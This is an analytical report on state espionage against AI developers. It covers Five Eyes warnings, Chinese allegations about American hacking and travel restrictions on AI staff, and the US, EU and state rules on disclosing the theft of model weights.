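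The best-known warning came in October 2023 from the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The heads of the five countries' domestic security services made their first joint public appearance in California, where they accused China of stealing technology.

### Five security chiefs at Stanford

The FBI convened the summit in Palo Alto a week after Hamas attacked Israel, according to *Clear Five-Eyed Focus Needed on Communist Espionage and Subterfuge*, from the British think tank RUSI. On October 17, FBI Director Christopher Wray answered questions on stage at Stanford University with his four counterparts: Ken McCallum of Britain's MI5, Mike Burgess of the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO), David Vigneault of the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) and Andrew Hampton of the New Zealand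 Security Intelligence Service (NZSIS).

According to the Hoover Institution's (2023) transcript, Wray spoke most directly about the theft of AI. He said that because America led the world in the technology, "the Chinese are keenly interested in stealing our AI", but he gave no example. He spent longer on what criminals and hostile states might do with AI, such as finding software flaws, writing better phishing emails and imitating a child's voice in a fake kidnapping. He also worried about theft and misuse together, saying that China had already stolen a huge amount of personal and corporate data and that AI would help it use that data.

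Burgess made the broadest accusation, that the Chinese government was engaged in "the most sustained, scaled, and sophisticated theft of intellectual property" in human history. He accepted that all countries spy and that China has every right to innovate. He was most concerned about the combination of stolen material with expertise that China had acquired openly through academic exchanges, joint ventures and company purchases.

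Burgess also came closest to describing a specific case. Stockhead's *Five Eyes go public over brazen China threat* reported his account of a spymaster's plot that ASIO had foiled at a leading Australian institute. He did not name the institute, so outsiders cannot check the account or tell whether the plot was related to AI.

McCallum's main point was that spies had become interested in people who had never thought about espionage, such as university researchers and the founders of small companies. He told the BBC that Chinese spies had tried to contact more than 20,000 people in Britain online, according to The Independent's *MI5 boss says Chinese espionage in UK on ‘epic’ scale*. That figure covers every field and counts approaches, most of which may have failed. In 2021 MI5 said hostile states had used fake profiles to approach 10,000 British people over five years. Because that earlier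 figure was not limited to China, the two do not show that Chinese activity had doubled.

Hampton said much less about China, which his service had recently named in an annual assessment as one of the countries behind espionage in New Zealand. He focused more on what companies could do about espionage.

Vigneault said China had passed laws "to force any person of Chinese origin anywhere in the world" to support its intelligence services. This is wrong, or at least badly worded. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organizations and citizens to support intelligence work. It places no such duty on a Canadian citizen whose parents came from Shanghai, though Chinese officials may still put pressure on relatives in China. An engineer with Chinese citizenship at an American lab is in a more difficult position, because the law's wording covers them. Vigneault's statement treats these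 two people alike, the mistake that critics of the warnings worry about most.

### Advice for start-ups

At the summit, the five services also issued security advice for young technology companies, called the Five Principles of Secure Innovation. The principles are to know the threats and to secure the company's working environment, products, partnerships and growth. The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) is the part of MI5 that advises businesses and universities. Its *Five Eyes launches the Five Principles of Secure Innovation* recommends that founders start with a short guide, on the grounds that security is cheaper and more effective if a company thinks about it early.

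Britain already had a longer version, a booklet from NPSA (2023) and the country's National Cyber Security Centre that also covers how to work safely with other organizations. A year later, the five countries turned the principles into shared guidance. ODNI's *Five Eyes Launch Shared Security Advice Campaign for Tech Startups* (2024), from the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, said the guidance would help protect companies from a range of threats, "particularly those from nation-state actors". RNZ's *Five Eyes alliance gives security guidance for tech start-ups* (2024) described the recommended measures as cost-effective.

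The guidance is sensible, but it was not written for a company like OpenAI. McCallum said at Stanford that it would be "a false victory" to make the average start-up as hard a target as MI5. He is surely right, since such a company would go bankrupt or stop inventing things, but some of what the leading AI labs hold may be worth as much to a rival government as many state secrets. RAND's work on model weights sets out much stronger defenses for these labs. The Five Eyes' advice is more useful to the small firms that supply the labs with data, software and contractors, and attackers may well target these firms first.

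McCallum had some evidence that advice like this changes behavior. MI5 had surveyed universities that received its earlier guidance, Trusted Research, and 84% had adjusted how they make decisions. He did not say whether those universities had lost less research as a result.

### The fake employers of 2026

On June 3, 2026, the five services published a joint bulletin about Chinese military intelligence officers who pose as recruiters. The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders* called it the partnership's first joint bulletin of its kind and reported thousands of advertisements. NZSIS's *Joint Five Eyes Bulletin* says the agency had raised the practice publicly in 2024.

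The bulletin explains the method in more detail than the speeches do. The full text, the Government of Canada's *Safeguarding our secrets*, says that the officers or their associates set up what looks like a private consultancy, think tank or recruitment firm outside China. They advertise online for defense or foreign policy analysts and rank the résumés by the applicants' likely access to sensitive information. A successful applicant writes a trial report on a subject such as international trade. The client then asks for "non-public" information, and the conversation moves to an encrypted messaging app. The client pays a few hundred to several thousand dollars per report and offers more for more sensitive material.

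This gradual approach probably works because no single step seems like treason. An expert who writes reports for a living may see the first one as ordinary freelance work, and has already taken the money by the time the questions become improper.

Court records support this description. In April 2025, a US court sentenced Korbein Schultz, an Army intelligence analyst, to seven years in prison for selling military documents. His buyer had found him through a freelance work platform and claimed to be a client at a geopolitical consulting firm. The bulletin mentions prosecutions without naming any, which seems odd because a public case would have made the warning more convincing.

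The bulletin does not mention AI. The main targets it describes are soldiers, officials and other people with security clearances. According to Reuters' *Five Eyes security alliance warns of Chinese espionage threat* (2026), the services said the spies wanted military, political and economic intelligence. But the bulletin also lists academics, think tank employees and anyone with links to policy or economics as at risk, which would include the AI policy experts whom TA419 wrote to. A spy posing as a client could commission a report on chip export controls from one of these experts without having to steal a password.

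In text it added to the Canadian version, CSIS says foreign intelligence services recruit people in Canada's public, private and academic sectors to obtain information, knowledge or technology "of high strategic interest". That could include AI, but CSIS gives no example.

### From stolen AI to dangerous AI

In more recent warnings, the services have talked much more about what AI might do than about who might steal it.

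In his annual speech in October 2025, McCallum said the number of people MI5 was investigating over possible work for hostile states had risen by 35% in a year, according to Paton Walsh's *'A new era'* (2025). A year later, he said MI5's caseload of state threats had quadrupled in a decade, according to CNN's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026). A fourfold rise over ten years averages about 15% a year, so the recent growth may be faster, although the two figures seem to measure different things.

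Both numbers cover Russia, Iran and China together, and neither is about AI. They also measure MI5's work, so they depend partly on how hard it looks for threats. McCallum said the service now devotes more resources to state threats than it did during the Cold War. More investigators would probably open more cases even if hostile states were doing no more than before.

McCallum spoke at length about AI in his 2026 speech and announced an AI Threat Assessment Center. Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026) reports that his greatest concern about the misuse of AI was that terrorists might develop biological weapons, and that he also considered AI a risk in itself. On China, he mentioned an alert that MI5 had sent to academics two weeks earlier and Britain's first convictions for national security offenses connected to Beijing. CNN does not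 link the alert or the convictions to AI.

Other statements from 2026 have the same emphasis. In June, the leaders of the Five Eyes' cyber agencies issued a call to action to organizations facing threats from AI, which *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats* (Muncaster, 2026) described as rare. On December 5, *British Spy Chief Warns of AI's 'Catastrophic Risks' and Cyber Disruption Ahead* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that a British intelligence chief had urged developers to open their labs and technologies to testing and to keep humans involved in all key decisions.

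A lab can open itself to outside testers and still guard against theft, but security becomes harder because more people and computers need access. The security services have said little publicly about how labs should do both.

The services may have changed emphasis without thinking theft has become less likely. AI became much more capable between 2023 and 2026, so its misuse became more urgent, and a public speech can cover only a few subjects. American officials have kept talking about theft. CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* (2026) covered the September advisory as an allegation that Chinese companies were stealing trade secrets. After Ding's conviction and Alfozan's arrest, the FBI's leaders spoke about protecting American AI.

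ASIO has continued to warn about technology theft in general. In a speech in July 2025, Burgess said espionage had cost Australia at least A$12.5 billion in the 2023–24 financial year, an estimate ASIO prepared with the Australian Institute of Criminology. He described a visiting academic with links to a foreign government who broke into a restricted technology laboratory and filmed its contents. In another case he described, spies stole the plans for an Australian invention, and cheap copies nearly bankrupted the company behind it. He did not identify the victims, as he had not at Stanford, and neither story was about an AI lab.

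### The Netherlands and Germany

Security services outside the Five Eyes have made similar accusations, usually about their own countries' strongest industries. In April 2024, the Dutch military intelligence service (MIVD) said Chinese spies had targeted the Dutch semiconductor, aerospace and maritime industries to strengthen China's armed forces. The general intelligence service (AIVD) had already called China the greatest threat to Dutch economic security.

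The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed to print the most advanced AI chips. Stealing its designs might eventually help a country make its own chips and avoid export controls. In July 2025, a Dutch court sentenced a former ASML engineer to three years in prison for passing sensitive chip information to someone in Russia.

The Dutch intelligence services included evidence in a February 2024 warning. They reported finding malware in a defense ministry network that fewer than 50 people used for unclassified research. They attributed it to a Chinese state actor with high confidence and published technical details so other organizations could search for the same malware. The attribution depended partly on secret intelligence, but anyone with the right skills could confirm that the malware existed and how it worked.

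Germany's domestic intelligence service, the BfV, has repeatedly described China as the country's greatest economic and scientific espionage threat. In April 2024, German authorities arrested three people on suspicion of obtaining technology with military uses for China's Ministry of State Security. Prosecutors' allegations concerned ship engines and a special laser, not AI. The Dutch and German warnings make it more believable that China runs a large effort to acquire foreign technology, but they are not evidence of any operation against an AI developer.

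### Which claims can outsiders check?

Roughly speaking, some of the services' statements describe a case, some give a number, and the rest make a claim without either. The table lists the main statements.

| Claim | What kind of claim it is | Whether public evidence can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Wray, 2023: China is "keenly interested" in stealing American AI | Assertion | Partly. Later incidents fit it, but none proves that the government was behind them |
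| Wray, 2023: China has a bigger hacking program than all other major nations combined | Assertion | No. Governments do not publish the size of their hacking programs |
| McCallum, 2023: Chinese spies approached more than 20,000 people in Britain | Number | No. MI5 has not explained publicly how it counted them |
| Burgess, 2023: ASIO foiled a plot at an Australian institute | Case without names | No, unless somebody identifies the institute |
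| Dutch services, 2024: Chinese state malware in a defense network | Named case | Mostly. The technical details are public |
| Burgess, 2025: espionage cost Australia at least A$12.5 billion a year | Number | Partly. The institute published its reasoning |
| Five Eyes, June 2026: fake recruiters led people to break the law | Cases without names | Yes. Court records describe matching cases |
| NSA, CISA and FBI, September 2026: six companies copied American models | Named cases | Partly. The advisory gives dates and models |

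Most of the claims that are easiest to check are not about stealing AI. The exception is the September advisory, which had mixed results when checked. Because the agencies gave dates and names, readers could spot mistakes such as the impossible dates for DeepSeek. These mistakes don't show that the advisory is less reliable than a speech with no details, because the speech may contain just as many that nobody can find.

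Wray's claim about China's interest in American AI has held up fairly well. When he spoke, Ding had already copied most of the files he took from Google, and SweetSpecter wrote to OpenAI's staff seven months later. Wray was talking about the Chinese government, however, and nobody has publicly shown that it was behind either case. The cases show only that people with some connection to China tried to get American AI secrets, as he predicted.

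### The China Initiative

Warnings like these can do harm when officials act on them too eagerly. The best-known example is the China Initiative, a US Justice Department program that ran from November 2018 to February 2022. It was meant to stop economic espionage, but many of its cases were against academics accused of not disclosing Chinese jobs or funding on grant forms.

Anming Hu, an engineering professor at the University of Tennessee, went on trial in 2021 for allegedly hiding his work with a Chinese university from NASA. An FBI agent admitted in court that he had told Hu's university, wrongly, that Hu had links to the Chinese military. The jury could not agree on a verdict, and the judge then acquitted Hu. By then he had lost his job and spent more than a year under house arrest, though the university later took him back.

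Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was arrested in January 2021 over similar accusations. Prosecutors dropped the case a year later, after learning that the Department of Energy had not required him to disclose the connections in question.

*MIT Technology Review* found in 2021 that almost 90% of the people charged under the program were of Chinese heritage. That figure alone does not prove that investigators were biased, since Chinese intelligence services do try to recruit people with family in China. The failed cases are better evidence of a problem. In Hu's case, the FBI suspected spying, found none, and ended up with an accusation about paperwork.

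Matthew Olsen, the official who ended the program, said he had found no sign that prejudice had driven the department's decisions. He acknowledged that the program had helped create a perception that prosecutors used a lower standard for people with ties to China. He also said the department would continue to pursue Chinese espionage.

Fear spread well beyond the people who were charged. In a survey published in 2023, the sociologist Yu Xie and colleagues found that 72% of Chinese American scientists who responded did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 42% were afraid to do research. The true proportions may be lower, because people who feel strongly about a subject are more likely to answer a survey about it, but even half those proportions would be bad for American science.

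They would be bad for American AI in particular, because the labs employ many researchers who were born in China. If some of them leave for Chinese companies, they will legally take much of what they know with them, so a program meant to protect American technology could help those companies acquire it.

At Stanford, Condoleezza Rice, who chaired the discussion, asked Wray about Asian Americans who felt under suspicion. He answered that the threat was the Chinese government and the Communist Party, not the Chinese people, and that "it sure as heck is not Chinese Americans", who were often victims. As an example, he described a student in the United States who praised the Tiananmen Square protesters. Within a day, security officials visited the student's family in China. Vigneault and Burgess also said they did not want to stigmatize anyone.

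There is no reason to doubt that they meant this reassurance, but it was about their intentions, whereas critics of the China Initiative objected to its results. Vigneault's remark about "any person of Chinese origin" came from the same conversation, and a manager at an AI company who took it literally might well decide not to hire anyone of Chinese origin.

A lab may also make the opposite mistake and miss real spies if staff are told that worrying about Chinese espionage is racist, as Aschenbrenner said he was at OpenAI. Applying the same rules to everyone would probably avoid both problems. For example, a lab could limit who can open sensitive files and investigate unusual copying from any account. These rules would work equally well against a thief with no connection to China.

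### Secrecy and self-interest

A more basic complaint is that outsiders have to take the services' word for most of this. The services also benefit from being believed, because fear of foreign spies helps them win money, legal powers and recruits. *UK agency alleges China AI cyberattack threat* (Guo and Li, 2026) reports a Chinese security expert's claim that a British agency warned about Chinese AI cyberattacks to protect Britain's own ability to carry out such attacks.

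A motive to exaggerate is a reason to treat the services' claims with caution, but it does not show that they are false. Companies that suffer a theft have the opposite motive and may well understate the problem. OpenAI did not tell the FBI or the public about the 2023 breach of its forum, and Google's shareholders are unlikely to have welcomed the news about Ding.

The services withhold cases for several reasons. Publishing details can reveal an informant or an intercepted line of communication, or damage a prosecution. In October 2026, McCallum refused to say more about a suspected Iranian plot against a British airbase because investigations were still under way. Victims also often want to remain anonymous, and would be slower to call for help next time if a service exposed them.

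The services also say they share more in private. Wray told the Stanford audience that the FBI sometimes gives universities "very specific technical indicators" of an attack on them. Each of its 56 field offices has one coordinator for companies and another for academia. A speaker whom the transcript labels as Wray, but who was evidently Vigneault, described a difficult conversation with a Canadian business leader whose company's components had ended up in Russian drones in Ukraine. He said that it was "not enough to cry wolf" and that it takes concrete examples to persuade people.

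That is a good argument for publishing more of them. These reasons justify secrecy about a live investigation, but they are much weaker for a case that ended years ago. The Dutch services published details of an intrusion into their country's defense ministry with no obvious serious harm. An AI lab may receive excellent private briefings, but legislators and the public, who have to decide how much security to require of labs, mostly have only the speeches to go on.

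### How the warnings compare with the known incidents

The warnings describe methods that do not appear in any of the public AI cases. Wray spoke of joint ventures and investments that give China access to a company's technology, and McCallum spoke of university research. No public case since 2023 appears to involve a Chinese investor obtaining a leading lab's secrets through an investment. The closest is that of MiraclePlus, which invested in Ding's company, but Ding had already taken the files. It would not be surprising if such acquisitions had happened without becoming public, since a legal investment leaves no malware and gives prosecutors little to charge.

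The five chiefs concentrated on China in 2023, and warnings about stolen AI have rarely mentioned any other country. But the engineer accused of bugging OpenAI had connections to Saudi Arabia, and prosecutors say the man who followed Palantir's employees worked for Russia. The Palantir case fits McCallum's more general remarks about Russia in 2026, when he said Western governments had expelled so many Russian officials that Moscow now had to pay criminals to do its work.

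None of the services appears to have said publicly that a government has stolen the weights of a leading AI model. Wray's remark was about what China wanted, and the September advisory was about answers from chatbots. The services may not know of a theft, or they might be keeping quiet about one to avoid revealing how they found out, so their silence is not strong evidence either way.

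## Reported targeting of Chinese AI developers, and Beijing's account

Hackers have attacked Chinese AI developers too, although much less is public about it. In January 2025, floods of traffic disrupted DeepSeek's chatbot just as its R1 model was becoming famous. That July, a Chinese security firm reported that hackers it believed were based in North America had been stealing emails from Chinese technology companies, with AI developers among their targets. Beijing denies hacking anyone and calls the United States the main offender. American officials now admit to spying on China, but nobody has publicly shown that the United States has stolen secrets from a Chinese AI lab.

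### The attacks on DeepSeek

On January 27, DeepSeek wrote on its status page that it was temporarily limiting registrations because of "large-scale malicious attacks". It did not respond to questions about where the attacks came from, according to The Record's *OpenAI rival DeepSeek limits registration after ‘large-scale malicious attacks’*.

Chinese security firms mostly described distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many machines send a service so much traffic that real users cannot get through. According to a timeline that the security company ANY.RUN compiled from reports in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, the attacks started in early January, changed method on January 22 and peaked on January 28. Attackers also tried to get in by guessing passwords, allegedly from American internet addresses. On January 30, two botnets, HailBot and RapperBot, joined the attacks.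 A botnet is a collection of infected devices, often home routers and cameras, that an outsider can control without the owners noticing.

XLab, a research lab at the Chinese security firm QiAnXin, thought someone had hired the two botnets used against DeepSeek. It told Global Times that both frequently "take orders" (*Cyberattacks against DeepSeek escalate with botnets joining, command surging over 100 times*).

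Some of the coverage emphasized American IP addresses, as in the Global Times headline *DeepSeek faces surging cyberattacks, US IPs among thousands targeting Chinese AI start-up*. *The Undercurrent Behind the Rise of DeepSeek*, by NSFOCUS, another Chinese security firm, lists the United States as the largest source of attack infrastructure, with 20%, ahead of Britain with 17% and Australia with 9%; more than half was outside those three countries.

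An internet address shows roughly where a machine is, but not who controls it. An infected camera in Ohio can attack DeepSeek without its owner's knowledge, and people abroad can easily rent American servers. The United States also has a large share of the world's servers, so it will often rank near the top of such lists whoever the attackers are.

In August 2025, US officials said they had taken control of the RapperBot botnet and identified its alleged operator, a resident of Eugene, Oregon, according to NSFOCUS's *US Officials Claim to Have Gained Control of the RapperBot* (2025). Someone in the United States may therefore have supplied part of the attack on DeepSeek. But RapperBot had attacked targets in more than 80 countries, including the United States. QiAnXin also blamed it for crashes at Elon Musk's X in March 2025, according to Global Times' *Musk’s X outage linked to same botnet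 that targeted DeepSeek*. Almost anyone can hire a botnet of this kind, and nobody has publicly said who paid for the attack on DeepSeek.

NSFOCUS inferred that a professional team was responsible, partly because the attackers adjusted quickly when DeepSeek changed its internet addresses. That may be right, but a professional team could be criminal rather than state-linked.

The attacks are also poor evidence of espionage, because a flood of traffic does not copy files. Only the password guessing looks like an attempt to obtain information, and nobody has reported that it worked. A spy would have had an easier option anyway, because anyone on the internet could open a DeepSeek database containing chat histories and secret keys, which the security company Wiz found that same week.

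### NightEagle

The hacking that QiAnXin attributes to a group it calls NightEagle is much more like the attempts on American labs. Two QiAnXin teams presented their findings at a security conference in Malaysia in July 2025, according to Risky Business' *Chinese researchers claim to find new North American APT*. The group had apparently been active since 2023, and its targets included Chinese chipmakers, quantum technology firms, AI companies and the defense industry. It seems to have used a previously unknown flaw in Microsoft Exchange, which runs organizations' email. The flaw let the hackers read any mailbox on an affected server, The Hacker News (2025) reported. They also targeted source code and backups.

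If QiAnXin is right, NightEagle got further than SweetSpecter or TA419, neither of which is publicly known to have broken into an account at its targets. But no AI company appears to have said publicly that it was a victim, so it is unclear whether the hackers took anything from an AI developer or only tried to.

The evidence about who the hackers were is weaker. QiAnXin placed the group in North America because it worked only between 9 p.m. and 6 a.m. Beijing time. Those hours fit a nine-to-five office on the US East Coast, where the working day runs from 9 p.m. to 5 a.m. Beijing time in summer and from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. in winter. They fit an office in Toronto equally well, and hackers anywhere might prefer to work while their victims are asleep. Unit 42 also used working hours when it linked Phantom Taurus to China, but it had stronger evidence as well.

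Risky Business described NightEagle as using its own malware and separate servers for each victim. Together with the Exchange flaw, this suggests a well-funded group, most likely backed by a government, though the group's working hours cannot show which one.

### What Chinese officials have alleged

China's national computer emergency team, CNCERT, has accused American intelligence of stealing trade secrets. In December 2024 it described attacks on a research institute for advanced materials, where it said hackers had infected more than 270 computers, and on a large company in smart energy and digital information. CNCERT later said that in one of these cases the hackers worked only on American weekdays and stopped for major US holidays. This is better evidence of American origin than NightEagle's nighttime activity, because hackers elsewhere would have no reason to observe American holidays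 unless they wanted to pass for Americans. CNCERT named neither victim, and neither seems to have been an AI developer.

The Ministry of State Security often warns the public about foreign spies, but its statements about AI mostly concern what the technology can do. In September 2026 the minister, Chen Yixin, cited Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs that finding software flaws and writing malware were becoming much faster. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) noted that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China.

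The ministry has been more specific about recruitment. On June 7, 2026, four days after the Five Eyes warned about fake Chinese recruiters, it said foreign espionage agencies were hiring people in China online for part-time photography and paid research. The agencies sent these people to military and technology exhibitions to take pictures and measurements, according to Global Times' *Foreign espionage agencies recruit individuals in China through paid photography, research tasks* (2026). The ministry said an analyst could use the layout of a circuit board to estimate how well an electronic warfare system resists jamming. The recruitment method is much like the one in the Five Eyes' bulletin, and both sides may well use it. The ministry's examples concerned weapons and electronics, and none involved an AI lab.

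### Limits on travel by AI staff

In February 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. According to a summary in the Taipei Times (2025), officials feared that travelers could reveal confidential information about China's progress. They also worried that the US might use a detained executive as a bargaining chip, and the Journal drew a parallel with the Huawei executive whom Canada had detained at Washington's request. GZERO Media (2025) noted that there was no formal ban at that point, only warnings from officials in cities such as Beijing and Shanghai.

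The limits have become stricter since then. Bloomberg reported that from early 2026 some top AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval to go abroad. Such rules had mostly applied to executives of state companies and scientists in sensitive fields. On September 28, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now needed permission as well, even for short trips. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of the story, points out that this is not a blanket ban and may not cover every restricted person's family.

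These accounts depend on anonymous sources, but published rules set out some of the government's powers. Since September 15, 2026, China has been able to stop citizens from leaving if they break its technology export rules in ways that might endanger the country's industrial or technological security. Chong Ja Ian, of the National University of Singapore, said in AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that the activities covered "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted".

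Fear of foreign spies is probably only part of the explanation. Officials became more worried about losing technology and talent after Meta bought the AI startup Manus for $2 billion, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), another summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Beijing later made Meta undo the deal. Engineers' relatives usually know no secrets worth stealing, so requiring them to ask permission makes more sense as a way to stop engineers from emigrating.

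Chinese officials also worry about information leaving through chatbots. In June 2026, the Ministry of State Security warned developers about relay services, which are unofficial resellers of access to foreign models in China. *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026) reported concerns about privacy breaches and illegal trading of data. In September, according to InternetUA, Gizmodo reported that China's internet regulator was investigating whether the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed users' requests to Claude, a leak that would not require a foreign spy.

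### Denial and counter-accusation

When Western governments accuse China of spying, Chinese officials usually deny it and often accuse the United States of doing worse. In September 2026, MI5 said more than 100 academics in Britain had contributed to projects, some of them on AI, funded by an institute with close ties to China's Ministry of State Security. The Chinese embassy called the allegations "imaginary and purely fabricated", according to *UK accuses China of using academics to spy on AI* (2026).

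On September 8, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, told a conference that competition with China required different intelligence targets because much of the relevant information was in the private sector, MeriTalk reported. His comments gave Beijing new material for its accusations. Global Times' *CIA seeks to use all aspects of spying against China* (2026) noted that the New York Times had called them "rare".

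Three days after the speech, China's Ministry of Commerce accused the United States of openly treating Chinese companies as "legitimate targets" for espionage, according to Xinhua's *China slams U.S. espionage against Chinese enterprises* (2026). The phrase seems to be the ministry's own, but it is close to what Ellis meant. In the Chinese text, Xinhua's *商务部新闻发言人就美国中情局高官公开表示对中国开展间谍活动答记者问* (2026), the ministry also called American intelligence agencies the world's number one habitual spies.

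After meeting Xi Jinping in May, President Trump told reporters that Xi had brought up American attacks on China, and added, "We spy like hell on them too" (Nextgov's *Trump says he and Xi discussed cyberattacks and spying between US, China* (2026)).

Beijing is therefore right that the United States spies on China. This does not support Beijing's own denials, since each country can spy on the other. Outsiders cannot check which country spies more.

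### Would American spies help an AI lab?

A directive that President Obama issued in 2014 allows US agencies to collect foreign trade secrets to protect national security, but not to give American companies a commercial advantage. President Biden reaffirmed this rule in 2022. The Chinese ministry cited both documents when it accused Washington of hypocrisy. In 2015, Xi and Obama agreed that neither government would support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage.

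The American rule limits the purpose of spying but does not prohibit spying on foreign companies. An agency could copy a Chinese lab's training methods to judge how soon China's military might benefit from them. It could not give those methods to OpenAI just to help it sell a better chatbot.

This distinction is hard to maintain for AI. A company may sell much the same model to businesses and to the armed forces, so helping it compete can look like helping national defense. In May 2025 Ellis said the CIA's top priority was China, and in particular helping American companies keep "a decisive technological advantage" in areas such as AI (Axios' *Tech race with China is top intel priority, deputy CIA director says* (2025)). Agencies could do some of this within the rule, for example by warning companies about Chinese spies, but the stated goal sounds very close to the one the directive forbids.

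CIA officers have traditionally disliked the idea of spying to help American companies. One told Robert Gates, the agency's director in the early 1990s, that he was prepared to give his life for his country "but not for a company". David S. Cohen, a former deputy director, recounts this in *The Case for Economic Espionage* (2026), where he argues for lifting the ban. Cohen thinks American security now depends on advances made by private companies, so agencies should pass foreign commercial secrets to the American firms that could use them. He also wants rules to protect competition and prevent political abuse.

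Cohen's essay implies that the ban was still in force in October 2026. There is no public evidence that an agency has broken it to help an AI company, but outsiders would find such help very hard to detect. The purpose of a theft may make little difference to a Chinese lab that has lost its methods.

### Why less is known about Western operations

The security firms that described the attacks on OpenAI's staff and American policy experts get much of their telemetry from Western customers, while a Chinese lab is more likely to hire QiAnXin or NSFOCUS. Even a firm with customers in many countries may look mainly for attacks from certain countries. The *Annual APT Report 2025* from Trend Micro, a Japanese company, covers groups aligned with Russia, China and North Korea but no American operations.

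Security firms also have reasons to publish selectively. Western governments buy a lot of security products, and a firm that exposed one of their operations might lose business. Chinese firms have the opposite incentive, since Beijing will welcome reports of American hacking much more than reports of Chinese hacking.

Language is another barrier. The English version of *Analysis of Botnet Samples Related to Attacks on Deepseek* (2025), by the Chinese security firm Antiy, is an AI translation. Many Chinese reports have no English version, so there may be cases involving AI labs that few foreigners have noticed. QiAnXin made more effort to reach foreigners, presenting its NightEagle findings abroad and publishing them on the code-sharing site GitHub. Dark Reading covered the findings, and Today's General Counsel's *NightEagle Exploits Microsoft Exchange Vulnerability to Target Chinese Tech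 and Defense* (2025) said they reversed "the usual narrative".

Western hackers may also be harder to track. If a group uses different servers for every victim, as NightEagle reportedly does, analysts can't link its attacks through a shared server.

The courts may make the biggest difference to what the public learns. Most of what is known about Ding, Alfozan and D'iu comes from US court filings, which outsiders can read and defense lawyers can dispute. Chinese courts normally try espionage cases in secret. If China caught an engineer copying DeepSeek's files for the CIA, the public might learn only that someone had gone to prison, or might learn nothing.

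## What AI companies disclose, and what they have changed

If a foreign government steals an American AI lab's training methods, the lab often has no legal duty to tell the public. Every US state requires companies to notify people when someone steals certain kinds of their personal data, such as bank account numbers, but model weights and research notes are not personal data. A few newer rules cover some AI secrets, but they exist mainly to protect investors or prevent disasters. Most of the known thefts and attempts would either fall outside these rules or be disclosed only to a regulator.

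### What a listed company has to publish

Since December 2023, companies with publicly traded shares in the United States have had to disclose any "material" cybersecurity incident in a public filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company must file within four business days of deciding that the incident is material. That decision may come weeks after the company discovers the incident, although the SEC forbids unreasonable delay. The attorney general can postpone disclosure if it would put national security or public safety at substantial risk, and a government's theft of an AI model might well qualify.

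The theft of a leading model's weights would probably be material to a company like Anthropic, whose business depends on one family of models. The theft of training methods is harder to judge because their value depends on who has them. A failed phishing email would almost never be material. For a material incident, the company has to describe what happened and the likely effect on its business, but not who did it.

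Google's handling of Linwei Ding's thefts suggests how much discretion the rule gives companies. Google found his earlier uploads at the end of December 2023, less than two weeks after the rule took effect. Its parent company, Alphabet, does not appear to have filed a notice about them, and the public learned of the thefts from the indictment the following March. Alphabet had revenue of about $307 billion in 2023, so it could reasonably have concluded that investors would not care much, though the same theft might be material to a small company. The rule therefore requires the least disclosure from the largest companies, which hold some of the most valuable AI secrets.

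Companies sometimes disclose more than they have to. In January 2024, Microsoft used the new form to report that hackers it linked to the Russian government had read some senior leaders' email, although it said the intrusion had not materially affected its operations.

The rule covers only incidents that happen on or through a company's information systems. It probably would not cover a recorder hidden behind a television or a researcher talking too freely at a party, even if the researcher revealed more than a hacker could have found.

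### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a government stole the weights and quietly used them to speed up its own research, the lab would not have to report the theft under that provision. The law's list of incidents does not include the theft of algorithmic secrets.

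The public would not see a report anyway, because SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law. From 2027, the office must publish an anonymized summary each year. Large developers must also publicly describe how they protect unreleased weights, though they can leave out details that would weaken their security.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would have covered a theft of model weights that increased the risk of serious harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The amendments apparently included California's condition that someone dies or is injured.

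In June, Anthropic (2026) published a proposal for national rules that leaves out this condition. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes any unauthorized copying of a covered model's weights out of the company. This seems a better rule, because the harm from a stolen model may come years later or be impossible to trace to the theft. Anthropic also noted that the computing power needed to train a dangerous model may fall over time. That would also be a problem for California's law, which defines covered models by computing power.

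### The European Union and the White House accord

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. It defines these mostly by their results, such as deaths, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which goes further and requires them to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the copying of model weights out of the company, within five days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

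This is the clearest duty to report stolen weights in any of these rules. But the report goes to the AI Office, which must protect companies' trade secrets and has no general duty to publish it.

The newest American commitments aim to prevent incidents. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the companies may have to choose auditors before they know what the auditors will check. An auditor might find a theft that a company had kept secret, but auditors normally report to the company that hired them.

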